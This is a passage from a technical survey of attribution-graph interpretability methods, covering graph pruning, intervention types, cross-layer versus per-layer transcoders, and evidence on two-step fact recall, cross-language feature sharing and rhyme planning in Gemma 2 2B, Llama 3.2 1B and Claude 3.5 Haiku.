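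The two scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, each step is 80% complete, but after five steps only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the influence traces back to the prompt. Real graphs show the same gap. When Ameisen and colleagues used PLTs to trace how their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

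A high completeness score therefore means that a reader can explain most individual steps, but those steps may not connect into an explanation that begins with the prompt. Neither score measures whether the features make sense to a person, or whether Gemma uses the same mechanism as its transcoders.

### Pruning

To prune the graph, the library ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that reaches a chosen share of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges in the same way. Hanna and colleagues keep 0.8 of the node influence and 0.95 of the edge influence in their example for the Jordan prompt. The library's default for edges is 0.98.

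In the invented graph, the influences add up to 2.125. B, the input token and A together account for 79.4% of that, just short of the threshold, so pruning also keeps the error node that feeds the output. It removes the error node that feeds B. In the pruned graph, B appears to receive input only from A and the token, although a quarter of its input came from that error node. A graph may therefore look uncluttered because pruning removed some of its error nodes.

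For longer prompts pruning changes far more. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues found that it typically cuts the number of edges to about one five-hundredth. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. For one acronym prompt, they compared four settings:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
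|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the number of nodes a reader has to interpret. The Gemma graphs that Hanna and colleagues link to in their paper open on Neuronpedia at 0.6 and 0.7, so visitors first see less than the default settings would show.

The completeness scores in the table fall because the calculation counts whatever has been pruned as unexplained. According to the joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score of a pruned graph is computed by moving each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing A from the invented graph would turn its contribution of 2 into error, leaving only a quarter of B's input coming from the token. The replacement score would drop from 0.5625 to 0.1875. Comparing two graphs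 by their replacement scores therefore requires knowing whether each score was calculated before or after pruning.

### Labels and supernodes

Everything up to this point is automatic. The next part depends on a person's judgement.

The interface shows the pruned graph with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs, the passages on which the feature is most active, and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. The user labels the node, pins it to a separate diagram, and groups nodes that appear to have the same function. The page's URL stores all these choices, so a script can later extract the groups and intervene on them.

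Ameisen and colleagues analysed the Jordan prompt in their 18-layer model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. They found two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

The group the researchers labelled "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that responds to "Michael", one for the full name, several for other celebrities, and some polysemantic ones. One of the polysemantic features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers included such features because they had a relevant role on this prompt. Another researcher might have chosen different features for the group and produced a different diagram from the same graph.

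They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or connections, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. To draw an arrow between two groups, they add up the normalised edges from the source group to each member of the target group, then take a weighted average of these sums. The average gives more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own group. Without this weighting, features that mainly pass activity around within a group would make the group's outside inputs look weak.

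### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention in circuit-tracer consists of a layer, a position, a feature number and a new value. In the example by Hanna and colleagues, the code sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3, which is "Michael". If $z$ holds the original activations and $z'$ the altered ones, the library computes

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

and adds $\Delta$ to the MLP's output. Since $\Delta$ contains only the change, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed stays in place. The library then returns the new logits and the new activations of all features, so the user can see both whether the answer changed and which features changed with it.

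The three kinds of intervention differ in how much of the rest of the model they allow to change in response. Suppose that in the invented graph, A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 12, and a researcher switches A off.

In a direct-effect intervention, all other features keep their original values. A can then affect the output only through a direct edge. The invented graph has no such edge, so the output stays the same.

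In constrained patching, the library fixes each MLP's output within a range of layers chosen by the researcher. It sets each output to its original value plus the change from the intervention. After the range, the model runs normally. If the range covers layers 5 to 8, B loses A's contribution, so the output falls. If it covers layers 5 to 12, B still loses A's contribution, but its MLP's output is fixed, so the change goes no further.

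Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range after each change. B responds to the loss of A, later features respond to B, and features that were inactive can switch on. This captures more of the consequences, but each round of encoding and decoding adds errors, which can build up from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer to test graphs with constrained patching because it limits side effects and so tests a particular edge more precisely. The default in circuit-tracer is iterative patching, so a user who wants to test a graph as Anthropic did has to change the setting. Hanna and colleagues did this for their Dallas experiment on Gemma, which they constrained to layers 16 to 21.

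The choice of range can decide the result. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges for each group of features and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. This is a sensible way to test whether a group can affect the output, but it makes the effects look larger than they would with a range fixed in advance.

Constrained patching also guarantees that some predictions will be confirmed. With attention frozen, the effect of A on B follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge, so B is certain to fall by the predicted amount when the patching range ends at B's layer. Only the resulting changes in later features and the output test whether the graph is right. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effects, because those experiments used constrained patching over three layers.

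Each CLT feature writes to many layers, so intervening on one can count the same effect twice. In the original model, a change in layer 2's output may help cause the change in layer 3's. If a researcher adds the feature's decoder vectors at both layers while the model runs, layer 3 receives the effect once from the intervention and again from the model's own response to layer 2. Constrained patching prevents this by calculating the altered outputs before the run and holding them fixed.

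Direct-effect interventions can show whether a feature works through others. Hanna and Ameisen used them on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen3 14B continues with "an". Its graph contains "accountant" features, which might raise the probability of "an" directly or through features that promote articles. When other features were free to respond, multiplying features of this kind by five greatly improved the models' performance on prompts where they should have chosen "an" but hadn't. When the other features were frozen, the same change hurt performance as often as it helped. Direct effects alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, which suggests that the features for "a" and "an" are an intermediate step.

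## Do cross-layer transcoders give better graphs than per-layer ones?

The library builds graphs in the same way from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Researchers have found that CLTs give somewhat better graphs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B but take much more compute to train. The evidence for Gemma 2 2B is indirect.

### How one feature can replace a chain

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when a concept persists across layers, each PLT can learn it again. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 all add to a "Texas" direction at the word "Dallas". PLTs need a Texas feature in each of the five layers. Each feature can feed all the later ones, so the graph has five nodes with up to ten edges among them. A CLT can describe the same process with one feature that reads at layer 5 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 5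 to 9.

Shorter paths also lose less influence to error nodes. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a two-step path keeps 64%, about twice as much as a five-step path. A CLT graph can therefore have a higher replacement score even if each step is no better explained. Anthropic's graphs for the "telephone" prompt fit this pattern. With a CLT instead of PLTs, the average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and the replacement score rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

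However, CLT features are less flexible. A PLT feature in layer 9 reads the residual stream at layer 9, so it can stay off if attention has brought in contrary information since layer 5. A CLT feature in layer 5 writes to layer 9 based only on its activation at layer 5, so other features have to cancel its output if it no longer fits. A shorter graph is also an improvement only if the model itself uses fewer steps, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives reasons to doubt that it does.

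### What a CLT costs to train

A CLT's decoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so the smaller open CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 14 billion weights, several times as many as Gemma itself. Google DeepMind's PLTs have about 2 billion for the same number of features. The larger open CLT has about 85 billion.

Training a transcoder takes more memory than storing its weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. Lindsey and colleagues could store the weights in 16 bits, but they generally had to keep the averages in 32 bits because training otherwise became unstable. Each weight then takes ten bytes in total, so the smaller Gemma CLT needs about 140 GB before counting activations. An Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI research, has 80 GB. Researchers have to train all of a CLT's layers together, but they can train PLTs one layer at a time, and the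 PLT for one Gemma layer needs less than 1 GB.

Some of this computation is avoidable. Only a few features are active on each token, so a program can skip most of the decoder. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) built *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs that switches to this method once few enough features are active. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. They also compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. An academic group can therefore now train a CLT for the smaller of the two models in under a day.

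Training CLTs for larger models still takes a lot of compute. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*. In their timing tests on 128 GPUs, skipping the inactive features made each training step 2.9 times faster, but they write that the compute required still kept them from training larger CLTs. In their experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained part of the MLP outputs by only about 11%.

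### The joint comparison on GPT-2 small

In their joint August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues ran their main comparison on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They trained each type of transcoder on 100 million tokens, computed unpruned graphs for 260 curated prompts, and plotted the replacement score against L0. To make the comparison fair, they gave each type roughly the same number of parameters, which meant 131,072 features per layer for per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for cross-layer ones.

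The CLTs generally scored higher than the PLTs when at most a few hundred features were active per token, even though the PLTs had four times as many features. The researchers add that the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Ameisen and colleagues had also found that CLTs did better, using a different test on their 18-layer model. A replacement model built from CLTs matched the original model's most likely token more often than one built from PLTs with the same total number of features.

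The advantage may not extend to every kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two types on an image model and finds that the model behaves very similarly whichever type replaces its MLPs.

Replacement scores measure coverage, not whether a person can interpret the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's polysemantic MLP neurons would have a perfect score of 1. The joint comparison therefore does not show that CLT features are easier to interpret.

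The activation function mattered less than the choice between CLTs and PLTs. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, with ReLU and TopK close behind. But JumpReLU needed more tuning, because researchers control its L0 only indirectly, through a penalty during training, whereas with TopK they set the number of active features directly.

Zhuo and colleagues got the opposite result on Qwen3 8B. Their JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% for a CLT that used TopK in each layer. About 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating, compared with 3% of the TopK features. However, Zhuo and colleagues used a different penalty from the joint study's. Together, the two results suggest that the training recipe matters at least as much as the activation function.

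### Cheaper alternatives to a full CLT

Lindsey and colleagues also tested two designs that might offer the benefits of a CLT with less compute. One was the skip PLT, in which an early feature's output can pass through the linear connections in later layers and also affect later MLP outputs, much as a CLT feature does.

The other design was the incremental CLT. In an ordinary CLT, layer 9 has nine decoder matrices, one for the features of each layer from 1 to 9, while in an incremental CLT it has a single matrix shared by the features of all nine layers. A feature's activity at layer 9 is the sum of its activations in layers 1 to 9. The table shows how these designs compared in the joint study. A dash means the joint report gives no result.

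| Design | Decoder matrices for $L$ layers | Replacement score on GPT-2 small | Replacement score on Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | $L$ | Below CLT | Below CLT |
| Skip PLT | $L$, plus $L$ linear connections | No better than PLT, except at very low L0 | Above PLT, below CLT |
| Incremental CLT | $L$ | Similar to PLT | – |
| Incremental CLT with skip connections | $L$, plus linear connections | Similar to CLT | – |
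| CLT | $L(L+1)/2$ | Generally the highest | Above PLT |

The incremental CLT with skip connections seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it came close to a full CLT with far fewer decoder matrices per feature. The researchers were still investigating why the combination worked when neither change had helped much on its own.

### Why better reconstruction need not give a better graph

Among transcoders of the same design, those with lower reconstruction error also tend to have higher replacement scores. This relationship is less reliable across designs, partly because reconstruction error measures only the size of what a transcoder misses, while the effect on the graph also depends on the direction of what it misses.

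Two transcoders can have the same reconstruction error but produce graphs with different replacement scores. Suppose their error vectors at the same layer have equal length but different directions. If no later feature responds to the first vector's direction, its error node has no effect on the graph. If a later basketball feature responds to the second vector's direction, its error node may supply much of that feature's input.

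Skip connections cause a different mismatch. They pass on everything in the MLP's input, including errors from earlier layers. The reconstruction measure counts all of this in the transcoder's favor, but the replacement score counts only the part that came from features and tokens. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip connections carry early errors forward and increase their effect on later layers. This would explain why skip PLTs reconstructed GPT-2's MLPs better but didn't improve its graphs.

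The same team also tried to improve a set of skip PLTs by training them on GPT-2's predictions. They replaced all the MLPs at once, without error nodes, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities (zero means that they are identical). Fine-tuning changed the three measures as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
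| Unexplained variance (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions became much closer to GPT-2's, but its graphs became slightly worse, probably because the KL divergence and the replacement score measure different models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, which runs on the reconstructions alone, from the local one that an attribution graph describes. A later transcoder can learn to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes in the full model, but this doesn't help in the local model, where error nodes have already corrected those mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the two training goals might have worked better.

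Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they continued to train for low reconstruction error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who both worked on the joint report, found a similar mismatch when they used neurons instead of transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. In Gemma 3 4B and several other models, this gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. With 10 to 100 active features per token, graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 transcoders.

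A high L0 can also give a transcoder with poor reconstruction a good replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues computed graphs for 100 prompts with four CLTs. The JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, 0.589 compared with 0.617 for the top-scoring CLT. It also had more active features per token, 452 compared with 360. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to these extra features, which offer more paths from the prompt to the output. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only at a similar L0.

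### How sparse should a transcoder be?

Researchers can get a small graph either by training a transcoder with a low L0 or by training one with a higher L0 and pruning its graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared these approaches by pruning graphs from ReLU CLTs with different L0 values to different sizes. They recommend an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token in the final graph. For a graph with 10 features per token, this means training at an L0 of 50 to 100.

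A transcoder with a low L0 describes every token with few features, whatever output the user later wants to explain. Anything it leaves out becomes error, and the user cannot recover it. Pruning happens after the library has calculated how much each feature influences a particular output, so it can remove the features that matter least for that output. But heavy pruning removes important features too.

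The open CLTs may allow this much pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured one layer of each, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and found an average of 9 active features per token in the smaller Gemma CLT and 7 in the Llama CLT. If these layers are typical, about 230 features are active on each token across all of Gemma's layers and about 110 across Llama's. Following the recommendation would then mean pruning to roughly 25 to 45 features per token for Gemma and 10 to 20 for Llama. These figures are rough because the number of active features can differ greatly between layers, ranging from about 1 to 28 in the JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained.

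The library's selection of the sparsest available Gemma PLTs may conflict with this advice. A less sparse set with more pruning might cover more of the computation at the same final graph size, though it would need more memory and time.

### Evidence from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B

In an appendix, Lindsey and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs again beat PLTs, and the three activation functions again performed similarly. Skip PLTs still had lower replacement scores than ordinary PLTs with the same reconstruction error. But they reduced that error enough to score higher than ordinary PLTs at a given L0, which they had not done on GPT-2. This is direct evidence about the two designs on one of the library's original models, but it doesn't rank the Llama transcoders that users can download, which differ in size and training.

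Draye and colleagues, an independent team, trained CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They report that their CLTs explained about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and that graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Transcoders from outside the group that wrote circuit-tracer can therefore give good coverage on Llama. The team gives no scores for PLTs, so its results don't show how much the cross-layer connections helped. Its replacement score of 0.8 also isn't comparable with the 0.723 for GPT-2 in the joint report, because the prompts and the L0 differ.

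The joint report has no scores for Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind tested its transcoders on six layers of that model, but against SAEs that reconstruct the MLP's output. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the transcoders did worse in all six. These SAEs have an easier task because they are given the output they have to reconstruct.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the open Gemma CLT does use its cross-layer connections. For each feature, they calculated the share of its decoder's squared length that belongs to later layers. A feature that wrote only to its own layer, like a PLT feature, would score zero. They examined four layers each of the smaller Gemma CLT and the Llama CLT. Features that did not resemble any single neuron generally scored above 0.8, so they wrote mostly to later layers. In late layers, features that closely matched individual neurons scored about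 0.5. CLT features could therefore replace chains of PLT features, but the measurement doesn't show whether the resulting graphs are shorter or cover more of the computation.

The published Gemma examples don't settle this either, because Hanna and colleagues did not publish graphs of the same prompt made with both types of transcoder. They traced the Dallas prompt with the larger CLT and a Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt with the PLTs, and found the features they expected in both cases.

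## Do the small models recall facts in two steps and share concepts between languages?

Gemma 2 2B recalls at least one fact in two steps, and it can represent the concept of basketball separately from the language it is writing in. These are the clearest reproductions of Claude findings in a small model, though each comes from only a few prompts. The main evidence for Llama 3.2 1B is about languages and consists mostly of feature statistics.

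### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model could complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two ways. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, without representing Texas.

Hanna and colleagues traced this prompt on Gemma 2 2B with the larger open CLT. In the graph they share on Neuronpedia, they labelled six features on the word "Dallas" as "Texas" (in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20) and another group, on the final word "is", as features for capital cities. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues write that Texas features become active first, followed by "say Austin" features, and that there are also shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Haiku's graph had the same two routes.

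To test the Texas step, Hanna and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones. They found the California features by tracing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then, in the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value (presumably their value in the Oakland prompt). They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, so the last four layers could still change in response. They chose this range because it is late enough for all the altered features to have an effect.

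The paper gives the five most likely next tokens before and after the swap. In the table, "≤" marks a token outside the top five, so its probability was at most that of the fifth token.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | ≤ 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | ≤ 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | ≤ 0.041 |
| Fort | 0.036 | ≤ 0.041 |

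After this strong intervention, most of the probability that "Austin" lost went to "Sacramento" and to "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities (and of San Antonio in Texas). "not" kept its probability and "the" lost little, so the intervention did not simply disrupt Gemma's predictions.

The paper's text gives the prompt as the sentence quoted above, but the chart's title gives it as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The probabilities probably belong to the version in the text, because "not" is natural after "is" but odd after "in". The graph on Neuronpedia also follows the word order in the text. The joint report's graph uses the other wording, so Gemma seems to go through Texas with either wording, but only one set of probabilities is available for the swap.

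### What the swap shows, and what the shortcut leaves open

The swap is evidence against pure memorisation, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why "Sacramento" appears when California features replace Texas ones. Gemma's later layers seem to combine whichever state is represented with the request for a capital.

Lin's steering experiments in the Neuronpedia browser add some support for two-step recall. When Lin suppressed the Texas features, Gemma answered "Albany", which is a state capital, but of New York. When Lin suppressed the "capital" features, Gemma answered "Texas", the result of the first step alone. Adding a California feature gave "Sacramento" again. In the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Haiku, which named other state capitals when they inhibited the Dallas features and gave words that weren't capitals when they inhibited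 the "say a capital" features. Lin considers the Gemma results strong evidence but not proof, and the post gives no probabilities for them.

None of this shows how much Gemma normally relies on the Texas step. Suppose the Texas features add 1 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 4. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 changes their contribution from 1 to −4, which cancels the shortcut's contribution. "Austin" would become much less likely, even though the shortcut normally supplies four-fifths of its logit.

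Setting the Texas features to zero would measure their share better, because it removes their contribution without pushing in the opposite direction. In this example, the logit would fall only from 5 to 4. Hanna and colleagues don't report that test. The shortcut may be what keeps "Austin" at 0.087 after the swap, or the altered features may not capture all the information about Texas.

The same uncertainty applies to Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an introduction for general readers, describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The research paper concludes more cautiously that two-step reasoning coexists with the shortcut, which is also the better description of Gemma.

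### Two cities are not a dataset

The Gemma evidence for two-step recall comes from two cities, with a published swap in one direction. Anthropic tried more replacements in Haiku and found that some needed stronger injections. In those cases, the new features represented something other than a US state, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this mechanism. Hanna and colleagues tried only California, so their paper doesn't show whether Gemma has the same limit.

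A test over a whole dataset would involve asking the model hundreds of questions about cities and capitals, counting how often features for the right state appear, and measuring how much the correct answer's score drops when a researcher sets those features to zero. Neither the Gemma experiments nor the Haiku one did this. One difficulty is that a person has to label the features in every graph. Hanna and colleagues also write that researchers don't yet know how to combine circuits for single prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

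In the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that used other methods and found evidence of genuine multi-step recall in language models, though to different degrees in different contexts. So Gemma may not go through an intermediate step for every question that logically has one. It might have memorised the answers to common questions and need two steps only for rarer ones, or it might fail to connect two facts that it knows separately. The Dallas graph can't distinguish between these possibilities because it covers only one well-known pair of cities.

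### Separating basketball from Spanish

In Haiku, Anthropic had divided the "opposite of small" prompts into three parts that the researchers could change separately: the operation (opposite), the word it applies to (small), and the language. For example, replacing the "small" features with "hot" features from an English prompt made Haiku give the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the original prompt used.

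Hanna and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea on Gemma with the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". Gemma continues with "baloncesto", or basketball. They used Google DeepMind's PLTs this time and found two separate groups of features. One group is for basketball and is active on "Jordan" from layer 1 onwards and again on the last word. The other group, which they labelled "Spanish / non-English text", has 13 features on the last word, in layers 17 to 25.

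They then set the 13 language features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start marker and had Gemma continue the text. Gemma wrote "baloncesto en la NBA" without the change and "basket for the Boston Celtics" with it. ("Basket" is also an informal Spanish name for the sport, so the switch to English is certain only from "for".) The topic remained basketball when the language changed, as expected if Gemma represents topic and language separately. The paper prints only one continuation for each condition, and other runs could differ because Gemma samples its words at random.

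This is a weaker test than Anthropic's, which replaced one language with another and got an answer in the new language. Gemma may have switched to English because the suppressed features select Spanish in particular, or because they only mark the text as non-English and Gemma defaults to English without them. The label "Spanish" fits both explanations. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones and checking whether Gemma continues in French would help distinguish the two.

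Haiku also seems to treat English as a default. Its shared features for large size have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations, and other languages depend more on features that promote a word in only one language. If Gemma works similarly, suppressing any group of non-English features should produce English output.

Gemma represents basketball separately from Spanish, but this alone does not show that it uses the same basketball features in English. Showing that would require comparing the Spanish and English graphs feature by feature. In Anthropic's count for Haiku, 20 of the 27 shared features were active in all three languages, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. So even when Haiku activates the same features, their importance for the answer varies between languages. Hanna and colleagues give no such count for Gemma.

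The joint report also shows a Gemma graph for *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the French version of Anthropic's prompt about the opposite of "small". The report doesn't discuss the graph or describe an intervention, so the example adds little evidence. In Haiku, the features for opposites help turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. If Gemma uses the same mechanism, its graph would miss this important step, because attribution graphs treat attention as fixed.

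### Does a larger model share more?

Anthropic also measured sharing across many texts. The researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the paragraph. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features in two languages at one layer, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

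For example, if each version activates 1,000 features and they share 400 of them, the two versions activate 1,600 different features in total, and the overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25. The researchers compared the overlap between versions with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They needed this baseline because some features, such as one for commas, could be active in both texts whatever their meaning.

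The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. According to Anthropic's general introduction, which doesn't name the smaller model, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku.

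Two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The measurement also depends on the transcoders. One transcoder may have one feature for "dog" across all languages, while another has a separate feature for each language, even if the underlying models represent the concept in the same way.

In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited Anthropic's measurements and found that overlap also rises with the length of the text. This could be because longer texts collect more accidental activations, or because the model builds up a fuller representation as it processes more text.

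To decide between the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of a paragraph overlapped more than the first ones, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results fit the second explanation, since a model that has read more context has more to represent about that particular text. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat this finding as preliminary, like a result shared at a lab meeting. If it holds, tests with short prompts, such as those used for Gemma, may underestimate how much a model shares between languages.

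### Languages in Llama 3.2 1B

The closest thing to such a measurement on one of the library's original models is in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025). They trained CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and for a series of smaller models of their own, using equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The balance matters because a CLT trained mostly on English text may lack features for the other languages.

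They gave each feature a multilingual score. They counted the 16-token sequences in each language on which the feature was active, and converted the counts into shares $p_l$ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. This amounts to

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active only in French, about 0.43 if it is active equally often in French and English, and 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages. The researchers then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

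In Llama, the average is low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again towards the end, much like the overlap in Haiku. It jumps in the final layer, which the team suspects is a side effect of how it trained the CLT. The team's 12-layer models, with about 178 million parameters, show the same rise and fall whether English makes up 90% or 20% of the training text, and even when a model is trained without English. Sharing in the middle layers therefore doesn't require a dominant language.

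Harrasse and colleagues' conclusion that sharing is a property of the architecture goes too far, because their 4-layer models are also transformers but have similar scores in every layer. The researchers suggest that the pattern emerges only above a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models also learned from different text, a set of simple stories, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference.

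The scores show that Llama has features active in many languages, but not that these features represent the same meaning in each, since a feature for commas would also score close to 1. Anthropic's comparison with unrelated paragraphs helps separate such features from shared concepts, but the multilingual score includes no such comparison.

A small transcoder can also inflate the score by combining unrelated concepts from different languages in one feature. Harrasse and colleagues suspect this happens in the early layers of their 12-layer models. The risk is greater for Llama because limited GPU memory forced them to train a CLT with only about 4 features for each entry of the model's vectors, compared with 32 for the smaller models. Comparing Llama's curve with Haiku's overlap can't show which model shares more between languages. For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence reviewed here consists of single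 graphs, without a measurement over many texts.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77 to 89% of the features specific to one language are specific to another as well. This conflicts with the paper's definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences are in each. That should be rare, so the percentages are best disregarded.

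The team also used circuit-tracer to draw attribution graphs for Llama. The prompts included "English: Flower, Français:", an Arabic counterpart, and versions of "The best dish is" in different languages. In these graphs, language-specific features appear near the input and output, with language-neutral features in between. The team grouped the features by hand, as Anthropic did for Haiku.

### Where the language is chosen

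The three sets of experiments intervened on language at different depths. Anthropic replaced features in Haiku's first few layers, Hanna and colleagues suppressed features in Gemma's last nine, and Harrasse and colleagues worked on the late layers of their own models. Harrasse's team set one language's features to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes or a search for the right intervention strength.

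The late features are active on a large share of the tokens in their language. The team's graphs suggest that these features get input from early features and directly from the words of the prompt, so changing the early features would change the late ones too. However, they found early features that indicate the output language only in some contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark. Anthropic's prompts about opposites end with that mark, so the early features in Haiku may also be less general than the example suggests.

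### When another language fails

A model can share features between languages and still do better in one of them. Harrasse and colleagues gave their 12-layer models the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "* in five languages. The model trained on 90% English data failed in Arabic, and its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. When the team added this group to the model's activations, the model gave the correct answer.

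To correct failures like this, they strengthened the features for the right answer and suppressed those that copied the word from the prompt, trying multipliers up to 30 in each direction. Such a wide search makes it easier to find a setting that works, but the result still suggests that the model could produce the answer in Arabic but did not activate the necessary features strongly enough. The group was present in Arabic in the model trained on 50% English.

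The same problem affects questions that need several facts. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues observe that language models can answer a multi-step factual question in English but fail on the same question in another language. They ask whether the models lack the facts or just can't access them.

The published Gemma examples don't show whether the model uses the same features for two-step recall in different languages, because the Dallas prompt is in English and the Spanish prompt doesn't ask for a state or its capital. A Spanish version of the Dallas prompt would test both findings. If Gemma answered correctly, a researcher could check whether the same Texas features were active and whether swapping in the California features from the English Oakland prompt still produced "Sacramento". If it answered incorrectly, the graph could show whether the Texas features were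 absent or too weak to lead to "Austin".

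## Do the small models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B probably don't, and seem to select a rhyme only as they reach the end of the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, sometimes represents candidate rhyme words before the line begins. The evidence comes from four papers that use different tests for planning and partly disagree, and none repeats Anthropic's experiment exactly.

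### What planning looked like in Haiku

Anthropic gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise this ending, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, picking "rabbit" first and then writing a sentence that leads there.

Haiku's graph suggested that it planned the rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only on the newline token after "grab it". The researchers tested these features by suppressing both groups and injecting a feature for "green" from another poem, at one prompt position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened on the newline.

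The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", halfway through the line, the "rabbit" features fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead, without the comparison.

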